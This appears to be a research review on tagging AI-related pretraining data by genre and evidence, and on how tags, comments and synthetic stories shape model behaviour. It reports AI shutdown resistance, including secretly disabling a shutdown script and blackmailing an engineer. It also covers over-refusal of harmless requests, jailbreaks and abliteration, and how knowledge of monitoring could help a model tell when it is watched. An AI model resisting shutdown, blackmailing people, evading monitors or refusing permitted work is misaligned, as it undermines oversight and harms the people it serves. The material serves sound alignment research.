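| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |

In data selected by the DCLM-fasttext quality filter, comment sections supply about three times as much text as news articles. A developer who uses the filter may unintentionally favor forum speculation about AI over journalism.

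In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with 18 properties, including content type, depth of reasoning, commercial bias and how quickly the content goes out of date, but not factual accuracy. They found that some pages in another dataset's "high" quality tier were mostly marketing. Their best model scored 0.779 for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It needs about 10 GPU-hours per million documents, so labelling a billion pages would take about half the computing time that Tice and colleagues spent on training one of their models.

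### How much of the writing about AI is fiction?

No study seems to have measured how much of the AI writing in an open training corpus is fiction, speculation or research. This is a serious gap, because the case for labelling fiction depends partly on how much of it there is.

The closest available figures don't show how the documents about AI in a training corpus divide by type. Tice and colleagues counted everything their blocklist caught as one category. *Method, Mind, and Morality* covers newspapers and Twitter, not a training corpus. Šekrst counted phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", which occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile, but such phrases could come from either a novel or a news report.

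Wettig and colleagues have released their labelled corpus, so a researcher could easily make a first estimate by using keywords to find the pages about AI and counting the formats. The "creative writing" and "academic writing" categories would give rough figures for fiction and research. Speculation would need a new classifier, because it can appear in an essay, a blog, a forum or an academic paper.

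### Five documents about an AI that resists shutdown

Suppose that a corpus contains these five invented documents:

| Document | Source | Genre | Evidence | Portrayal of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Commercial publisher | Fiction | None, since the events are invented | Kind: a hospital computer ignores a shutdown order to keep patients breathing |
| Forum essay | Anonymous user | Argument | Reasoning from assumptions, with no test | Hostile: any capable AI will fight to stay on |
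| Research paper | University group | Research | 1,000 controlled trials, with logs | Deceptive: the model secretly disabled the shutdown script in 70 trials |
| Press report | National newspaper | News | Second-hand, from the research paper | Hostile: the headline is "AI refuses to die" |
| Company blog post | The model's developer | Announcement | The company's own test, with no data published | Reassuring: the old version resisted, and the new one complies |

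Existing tools could fill in much of the source and genre columns. Under Wettig and colleagues' scheme, the novel is "creative writing", the paper "academic writing", the press report a "news article" and the company's post "organizational news". The forum essay is harder to place. It could count as part of a comment section, or as a personal blog if the author also posted it on one.

Filling in the evidence column will require new work. A measure of reasoning depth might rate the forum essay as highly as the paper, although only the paper reports a test. A measure of commercial bias might flag the company's post but would not show that the company withheld its data. The press report adds no evidence. If 300 newspapers cover the same paper, the corpus will contain 301 documents about one experiment, so a good label would link the reports to the paper.

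### Credible documents and well-behaved AIs

A developer who gave more weight to credible documents would strengthen the influence of a research paper in which an AI deceives its operators and weaken that of a novel in which an AI is kind. The developer would also strengthen the influence of much of the serious literature on AI safety, which is about misconduct. The model might then answer more accurately when asked how often AI systems resist shutdown, without becoming any less likely to resist shutdown itself.

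Labels for how a document portrays AI can also mislead. If a story's hospital computer is kind but disobeys a shutdown order, tagging it "good AI" could teach a model that resistance is acceptable when the cause is good. Developers would have to decide whether to reward kindness, obedience or honesty, and label each one separately.

Even a correct description of the data may not predict what a model will do after training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could read a finetuning dataset and predict which kinds of misbehaviour it would cause. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models and 32 datasets. The AI's forecasts were well above chance but not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data. The researchers note that inspecting data at face value often does not show whether a model trained on it will become misaligned.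 Developers who use portrayal labels would therefore still have to test the trained model.

### What a document is, and whether it is true

A label can describe a document ("short story", "company announcement") or judge it ("accurate", "misleading"). The largest test of both kinds comes from Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, who attached 12 labels to each of 23.6 billion web pages. They measured agreement between labellers with a version of Cohen's kappa:

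κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two labellers agree on 76% of pages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52.

Hojel and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random pages. They then used Qwen2.5 32B to label the training pages for the small model in the last column.

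| Label | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 32B | Small model (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Document type | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Depth of reasoning | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The two larger models agreed with the reference models much more about what a page was than about whether it was correct. The small model seemed to do better on correctness, at 0.72, but it may have learned what correct writing usually looks like, since a model that size can hardly check facts better than its teacher model. The definitions make this easy because the higher grades require "precise definitions" and "strong command of technical material", which a fluent fake could appear to have.

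The case for describing documents is that people with opposed views can usually agree on the description. A sceptic and a believer in AI consciousness can both see that a text is a philosophy essay. A description also stays correct when the science changes. But the model then has to work out how far to trust each kind of document, and the experiments so far give little assurance that it will. A fraudulent paper also gets the same label as an honest one.

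The argument for judging truth is that it addresses inaccuracy directly. If a press report misstates a result, the label "contradicted by the original paper" might correct the error, but "news article" would not. A labeller can check release dates, benchmark scores and quotations against a record. Judging whole documents works much less well, because one page can contain both an accurate account of an experiment and a wild conclusion about the future.

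Developers could reasonably describe every document, add the kind of evidence it offers, and reserve truth labels for individual claims that someone has checked.

### When the experts disagree

Nobody knows whether AI systems could be conscious, so a labeller could not reliably mark that claim true or false. According to integrated information theory, a program on an ordinary digital computer cannot be conscious, whatever it does, while global workspace theory implies that a program with the right organisation might be. A labeller who marked essays on one side as unreliable would be taking a side in that dispute, and a model trained with those labels might then present that side as settled fact.

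Polling experts would not solve this. A label based on a survey could accurately show that most respondents doubted a claim, but it would show little about how strong their reasons were, and the survey's result could change within a few years.

Records can show whether a chatbot produced the sentence "I am conscious", and experiments can test whether such sentences depend on a particular internal state. Whether any experience lies behind them is disputed, so a label could name the position a document takes and mark it as contested. A transcript of a chatbot discussing its feelings could be labeled "model output". If Šekrst is right that neither a chatbot's denials nor its affirmations of consciousness are usable evidence so far, the transcript shouldn't count as testimony on either side.

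### Forged signals

Once a signal affects what models learn, people have a reason to fake it. Phishing sites already imitate the addresses and appearance of trusted ones. The signals in *CRED-1* are harder to fake from scratch, but someone who buys an established site gets its audience and reputation with it.

Style is becoming easier to imitate. *IdeaLens* (2026) used about a million web documents that a detector had classified as entirely human-written or entirely machine-written. Machine-written pages appeared in all eight formats studied and made up 58.7% of the academic writing in the study's training set. The researchers selected the documents for their experiment, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole web, but it does show that text can look like a paper even if no researcher wrote it. TNW (2026) reports that arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before review, now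 bans researchers who submit unchecked AI text.

An author could attack tags more directly by beginning a web page with "KIND: peer-reviewed research" and hoping that a model treats the line as a real tag. This is a reasonable worry, because the model that Gao and colleagues trained responded even to invented addresses. Fan and colleagues put their metadata between two special tokens they had added to the model's vocabulary. A developer can stop ordinary text from producing such tokens. An author then could not type a valid tag but might still fool the classifier that assigns tags.

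### Fringe ideas and famous institutions

Some ideas that lack credible backing turn out to be right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. Similarly, people argued on blogs and forums that an AI would have reasons to avoid being switched off, years before any laboratory had a model that could try. A labeller at the time might well have marked those essays as unreliable. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 models later blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown.

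That success doesn't mean the essays were right about everything, and most fringe ideas never have one like it. But "argument, untested" would have been a fair label both before and after the tests, while "unreliable" would have needed correcting. Developers can also relabel their data for each new model, which is a good reason to store labels separately from the text.

The opposite mistake is to treat prestige as evidence. Wettig and colleagues define a "knowledge article" partly by its publication on a moderated platform or by "a reputable source", so even a format label can contain a judgement about reputation. Gururangan and colleagues showed one possible result when they found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured newspapers from schools in wealthier areas. For AI, the most prestigious sources are often companies describing their own products. They have the best access to the facts but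 the strongest interest in how those facts are presented. The evidence label handles this conflict better than reputation, because it would mark a company's post as an unpublished internal test however famous the company was.

### Who assigns the labels?

At present, a few commercial models make most of these judgements, using definitions that small teams wrote. Wettig and colleagues used Llama to label pages, Hojel and colleagues used Qwen, and Idahl and colleagues used several leading models. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric "reflects one team's design choices", and that their models and the reference model may share errors that high agreement would hide. Some of the commercial services also refused to label problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand. Such services might also refuse to label detailed accounts of AI systems doing harm.

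Small choices about how to sort documents can have effects that persist through training. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that a classifier could identify which of several similar web datasets a passage came from, and could also recognise text generated by models trained on each dataset.

A developer has the access and computing power to label its own data, but it would be rating criticism of its own models. Outside fact-checkers are more independent, though they mostly rate news sites and may know little about machine learning. Volunteers can help with well-known sources, as Wikipedia's editors do, but not with millions of obscure ones. Whoever does the labeling could publish the definitions and labels, as Idahl and colleagues did for more than three billion documents, so that others can find mistakes.

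Using a language model as the labeller poses a particular risk for writing about AI minds. A model trained to deny being conscious might rate an essay that argues for AI consciousness as less correct, and the next model could then learn the denial from those credibility ratings. In DeTure's survey, Llama models almost never denied having preferences or experiences, while recent Qwen models usually did. Researchers could easily test for this bias by having both families rate the same essays on AI consciousness and checking whether the recent Qwen models give lower scores to the essays that argue for it.

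## Have tags changed how a model treats AI writing or sees itself?

Most researchers who have put judgements into pretraining data were trying to make models less offensive or less dangerous. Their tags record whether text is acceptable, which is easier to score than whether an essay about AI is credible. These experiments show how tags work when they contain judgements instead of addresses. Some later work comes closer to examining how a model sees itself.

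### Asking for good text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for a way to let a model learn from undesirable text without imitating it. Their method, conditional training, works like this:

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is computer code.
2. Score each sentence automatically. For toxicity, a classifier estimates how likely the sentence is to be rude or abusive.
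3. Put a "good" token in front of sentences that pass a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest.
4. Train the model on the text and the tokens together by next-token prediction.
5. When using the model, start its output with the "good" token.

This is the control-code method of Keskar and colleagues, except that the code marks a judgement about the text instead of its source. Korbak and colleagues found that marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents. Marking sentences would also suit writing about AI, because its reliability often varies within a page.

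The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model's output and 0.0011 for the conditional model's, about a thirteenth as high. Conditional training also reduced leaks of personal information and made Python code follow the official style guide more closely. Filtering out the bad text worked better than conditional training only on code style. Conditional training from the start did at least as well as ordinary pretraining followed by finetuning on the same feedback, and sometimes much better.

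Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things people don't want from a model, but none of their three tasks measured truthfulness. They also tested the conditional model with the "good" token in place. The results therefore show that a model can keep two kinds of text apart and produce one on request, but not what it would do if nobody asked for either, which is the usual situation when someone asks a chatbot about itself.

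### A tag as an alarm

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a single tag, a special token meaning that the surrounding text may be unsafe. The researchers inserted it at random positions in every passage their classifier had marked as unsafe, adding five tags for every 100 tokens of text. They never added it to safe text.

Because the tags appear in the middle of the text, the model can learn to predict them when a passage turns harmful. The researchers use these predictions to filter the model's output. Ordinary beam search extends several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. Their version, which never shows the tag to the user, also drops any continuation after which the model gives the harmfulness tag a high probability.

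A developer could do something similar with writing about AI by scattering "fiction" tags through the novels in a training corpus. If a chatbot trained on that corpus then wrote that it feared being switched off, a monitor could check how much probability the model gave to a "fiction" tag at that point. A high probability would show that the statement resembled fiction, but wouldn't prove that the model got it from fiction. This warning would take little compute, and the tag would be useful without changing any of the model's beliefs.

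The best time to introduce a tag may depend on how the developer plans to use it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studied tags alongside two other measures, rewriting harmful text and adding examples of refusal. Starting these measures in the middle of pretraining gave the safest model with ordinary generation, but starting at the beginning was safest with the tag-based search, perhaps because the search depends on how well the model has learned the tag.

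### Knowing about bad AIs without becoming one

Turner's essay on self-fulfilling misalignment suggested trying conditional training on writing about AI. A developer would mark documents that portray AI systems as hostile or deceptive, then prompt the model either without that mark or with an opposite one. The model would still learn what people fear about AI, but it should be less likely to treat those fears as a description of itself. Turner also suggested gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from chosen documents to a chosen part of the network.

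Both methods are attractive because they keep information that a filter would remove. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably hadn't learned which considerations matter when an AI could deceive people, because its training data contained very few examples of AIs in high-stakes situations. Their good-AI documents often showed an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. The researchers suggest combining three measures: adding good examples, putting existing discussion of misalignment into a new context, and removing only especially harmful material.

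Some material would stay harmful under any tag. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Such writing is dangerous because it is accurate, so a credibility tag would not protect against it and might make things worse.

Turner's mark would record how a document portrays AI, not how reliable the document is. A developer who wanted a model to be both well behaved and accurate would need separate tags for portrayal and reliability, and would have to check that the model responded correctly to the two together.

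Models may not correctly interpret a tag that contains a negation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used midtraining to teach models an invented marker meant to contain bad behaviour they learned later, then tested prompts that negated the marker. No model both interpreted the negation correctly and avoided misbehaviour entirely, so the marker's presence mattered more than whether the sentence negated it. A tag such as "not a research finding" might therefore work much like "research finding", and a separate token for each category would be safer than phrases with qualifications.

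The fence also didn't reliably survive reinforcement learning. Its survival depended partly on chance, and midtraining on more text, up to 1 billion tokens, didn't guarantee it.

### Could a marked character summon its opposite?

One reader of Turner's essay worried about giving a model's good character its own token, because of what online writers call the Waluigi effect. To play a character who is always honest and kind, a model has to represent honesty and kindness clearly, which makes the opposite character easy to specify by reversing those traits. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's training) that triggered the reversal could then bring out all the bad behaviour at once. The reader accepted that the effect might be negligible.

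The reply was a request for evidence. The best anyone offered was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. This suggests that a model's character can change as a whole. But the models in that research had no special token for their good character, so the finding can't show that such a token makes the change easier.

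### A being that appears in no other text

A developer could also give the model a new identity that doesn't appear in existing writing about AI. Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research tried this with Hyperstition, a project that produces stories about benevolent AI. In midtraining, they introduced a new token as the name of a kind of being. The token appeared only in stories, where these beings always behaved well. Hyperstition generated about 40,000 stories of roughly 10,000 words each, or about half a billion tokens. In the tests, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was one of these beings.

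The model chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did, but it still did much worse than a model trained on the synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs. The improvement is hard to credit to the stories alone, because the team added them to filtered data, and filtering by itself had reduced misalignment.

As with the rewritten novels, the gap may come from how little of the text describes good conduct and how little it resembles the test questions. So we can't tell from this experiment whether a new name works worse than the word "AI" when the amount and kind of teaching are the same.

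A new identity can also make a model describe itself inaccurately. The stories were about something like angels, and a chatbot that called itself an angel would be wrong. If its developers then taught it that it was an AI, its expectations about AI systems could apply again. A made-up name is more promising if the documents also explain accurately that it refers to a language model, how the model was trained, and which company trained it.

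### Comments instead of tags

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted comments into documents. They started with 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and proceeded as follows:

1. A classifier scored every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).
2. The team selected all documents that scored 3 or more, and an equal amount of harmless text. This came to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total.
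3. Another language model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a short reaction in the first person, 53 tokens long on average. It followed a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and power.
4. The team inserted the reaction at that point, after the same marker that would later open the assistant's turn in a conversation.
5. They trained the model on the documents and the reactions, leaving only the marker out of the loss.
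6. In post-training, they used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the same voice and cited the same constitution.

In the shutdown passage from the start of this report, a tag would appear at the top and read "short story, events invented". A comment would appear after the part where the system copies its weights, and might read "I wouldn't do this. The people running a system should be able to switch it off."

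A tag changes how the model predicts the text that follows, but Minder and colleagues blocked the rest of each document from using the comment, so the model learned to predict the document as if the comment weren't there. It also learned a second voice that reacts to such documents. A tag's influence must also carry over to text without the tag, since users' questions don't have one. The comment avoids this problem because its marker is present whenever the assistant responds.

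The team tested whether the models chose actions that fitted the constitution, from four options, and how often they chose a risky action in dilemmas that an AI might face. The table compares ordinary models with models that had seen comments throughout pretraining:

| Model | Fits the constitution, ordinary | Fits the constitution, comments | Reduction in risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, post-trained | 26% | 37% | 2.2 points |
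| 3 billion parameters, base model | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 points |
| 3 billion parameters, post-trained | 55.2% | 66.7% | 18.2 points |

The base models answered a differently worded prompt, so only comparisons within each row are sound. The two 3-billion-parameter models differed little before post-training but a great deal after. Minder and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplied a character and post-training attached it to the assistant, which they call persona binding.

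The benefits shrank when the team kept the post-training questions but used the original answers. The average success rate of jailbreaks rose from 12% to 39% for a model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining and again at the end. A developer who puts something useful into pretraining may therefore lose much of its benefit by post-training in an unrelated style.

Some of what the model learned from the comments did reach the assistant without post-training. When the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model trained with comments still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. This is good evidence that material from pretraining can appear in an assistant's answers even when post-training doesn't include it. A label's effect would have to carry over in the same way.

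Adding the comments only in a final stage barely improved results on the constitution test or the dilemmas, although it worked at least as well against jailbreaks. Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI added late in training changed their base models a lot. But those documents described the same situations as many of the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their training never targeted. Late training may teach a model what to do in familiar cases without changing how it approaches new ones.

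In one category of dilemma, where the risky action was to resist people's efforts to change the AI's behaviour or goals, the pattern reversed and the ordinary model chose that action least often. A constitution about treating people well may not teach a model to accept correction, so a developer who wants that would probably need comments that address it directly.

### Whose comment is it?

The version of the method that most resembles labelling worked poorly. When Minder and colleagues wrote the comments in the third person, or replaced them with summaries, the models did about as well as an ordinary model on the constitution test and resisted jailbreaks slightly better. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models absorbed negative thoughts most when the thoughts appeared as the models' own replies.

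The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the team compared these versions only in the smaller model, which scored 26% after ordinary training on a test where guessing would score 25%. A weak effect of third-person comments would be hard to detect at that level. The test also measured values, and a third-person note that a passage comes from a novel could stop a model from believing the passage without improving its values.

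The released model from *Safety Pretraining*, trained on harmfulness tags along with filtered and rewritten text, had the lowest constitution score in this comparison. It also refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the models with comments. After Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training, it refused 17.3% of harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. These results don't isolate the effect of the tags, and the model had also trained on different data.

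The study also partly tests the worry about opposites. Researchers can often stop a model from refusing requests by removing one direction from its internal activity, a procedure called abliteration. This broke every model's defences, with the largest drop in the models with comments. Minder and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer picture of harmful behaviour may be easier to push towards it. Yet the models with comments throughout pretraining still scored higher on the constitution test and the dilemmas, so removing the marked character's refusals did not make its opposite take over.

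### Does the model need the bad text?

Minder and colleagues also trained a model that saw the harmful documents but never learned to predict them, which is a form of filtering. This model did not make fewer risky choices in the dilemmas than the ordinary model. In a smaller test, they trained a model to predict the comments but not the harmful documents, and most of the benefit on the constitution test disappeared. Learning the text and a reaction to it together seems to have worked better than learning the reaction alone.

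This supports tagging over deletion, but the classifier behind the filter was poor. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 of the documents with the highest harm score. It agreed with the score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% as benign. The mistakes included domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. The filter therefore removed a lot of harmless text, and a more accurate one might have produced a better model. Comments can tolerate such errors more easily than one-word tags, because the model that wrote the comments could label a safety data sheet as harmless despite its score.

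### Two tests that nobody finished

Minder and colleagues prepared two further experiments that bear directly on credibility and self-description, then dropped both.

For the first, they wrote documents set in worlds with fictional science and varied how many of the documents had comments, to study how a model takes up beliefs. This could have shown whether a model believes a false document less when a comment accompanies it.

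For the second, they had about 10% of the comments mention a fact about the commenter, such as its name, its laboratory or its university. Three of the five facts, including that the assistant's name was Cato, also went into the post-training conversations, so apparently two appeared only in pretraining. If the assistant gave those two when asked about itself, then a self-description from the pretraining comments would have carried over to the finished chatbot.

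The released data still includes the documents and comments, and the team has also released its trained models, so another group could ask the questions without training a model.

### What if the model can tell the documents are fake?

Much of this work relies on machine-written documents, which a capable model may recognise as fabricated. It could learn that such documents exist to influence AI systems, and treat their portrayals of cheerful AIs as propaganda. This becomes more likely as models improve, so success with older or smaller models offers limited reassurance.

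Recognition doesn't always remove the effect, though. The stories Kutasov and colleagues used were plainly fictional, yet Claude still behaved better after training on them. A story about a kind AI can set an example even if no one believes it happened. The objection is more serious for documents that assert facts, such as a fake news report that a company's models never cheat. A model that recognized the report as fake would have reason to doubt the claim, and perhaps accurate statements from the same company too.

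Slocum and colleagues told their models that their training had included something false, but most of the false beliefs remained. Those models had 70 billion parameters and received only a general warning. A current model that could identify the particular documents might react differently.

Honest tags on real documents, such as "novel" on a novel, avoid the problem because there is no deception to detect. Developers could also label their synthetic documents honestly, for instance as "written by a language model for training". Training one model with that label and another without it would show how much the documents' influence depends on their being mistaken for genuine ones.

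### An experiment on tags and self-description

None of the experiments above tagged writing about AI by its reliability and then asked the model about itself. A direct test would train three models on the same documents in the same order:

- One has true tags on all writing about AI, stating the kind of document and the evidence it offers, such as "novel, events invented" or "research, controlled trials".
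- One has the same tags shuffled at random among those documents.
- One has no tags.

The shuffled version is essential because Fan and colleagues found that even five meaningless tokens in front of a document can improve a model. The researchers would exclude the tags from the loss and omit them from the last tenth of training, as in MeCo. They would then ask their questions without any tag.

Real novels and real papers differ in what they claim as well as in how reliable they are. The researchers should therefore plant some claims of their own, about harmless traits that no existing text gives to AI systems. In one corpus, the novels could show AIs that prefer to be shut down in the morning, while the research papers report a preference for the evening. A second corpus would swap the two. After training, the researchers would ask each model when AI systems prefer to be shut down, when it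 would prefer to be shut down itself, and which time it would choose in a simulated task. These are the main possible results:

| Result without tags in the question | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only the model with true tags favours the papers' claim | The tags limited what it learned from fiction |
| True and shuffled tags have the same effect | The extra tokens mattered, and their content did not |
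| All three models answer alike, but a tag in the question changes the first model's answer | The model learned the tags without believing fiction any less |
| True tags change answers about AI systems but not about the model itself | The tags affected its knowledge but not its self-description |

The third result would repeat the pattern of DOCTAG, which controlled when a claim came up without weakening belief in it.

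The researchers should ask the questions both before and after post-training, using example conversations that never mention the planted traits. They should also repeat each run, since one run isn't enough to distinguish a small effect from chance. By Minder and colleagues' figures, pretraining a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 790 GPU-hours. Three versions, two corpora and three repeats make 18 runs, which would take about 14,000 GPU-hours. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the same 18 runs would take about 113,000.

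The larger model may be necessary, because comments reduced risky choices by 2.2 points in the smaller model and 18.2 in the larger one. Finding no effect of tags in a small model would therefore not settle the question. Running everything at the small size and repeating only the true and shuffled tags at the large one would take less compute.

A fourth version with first-person comments about reliability in place of tags would also be useful. After the shutdown passage, the comment might read, "This is a scene from a thriller, so I wouldn't take it as evidence of what AI systems do." Minder and colleagues tested comments that expressed values, and this version would show whether the same method can teach a model to doubt a source.
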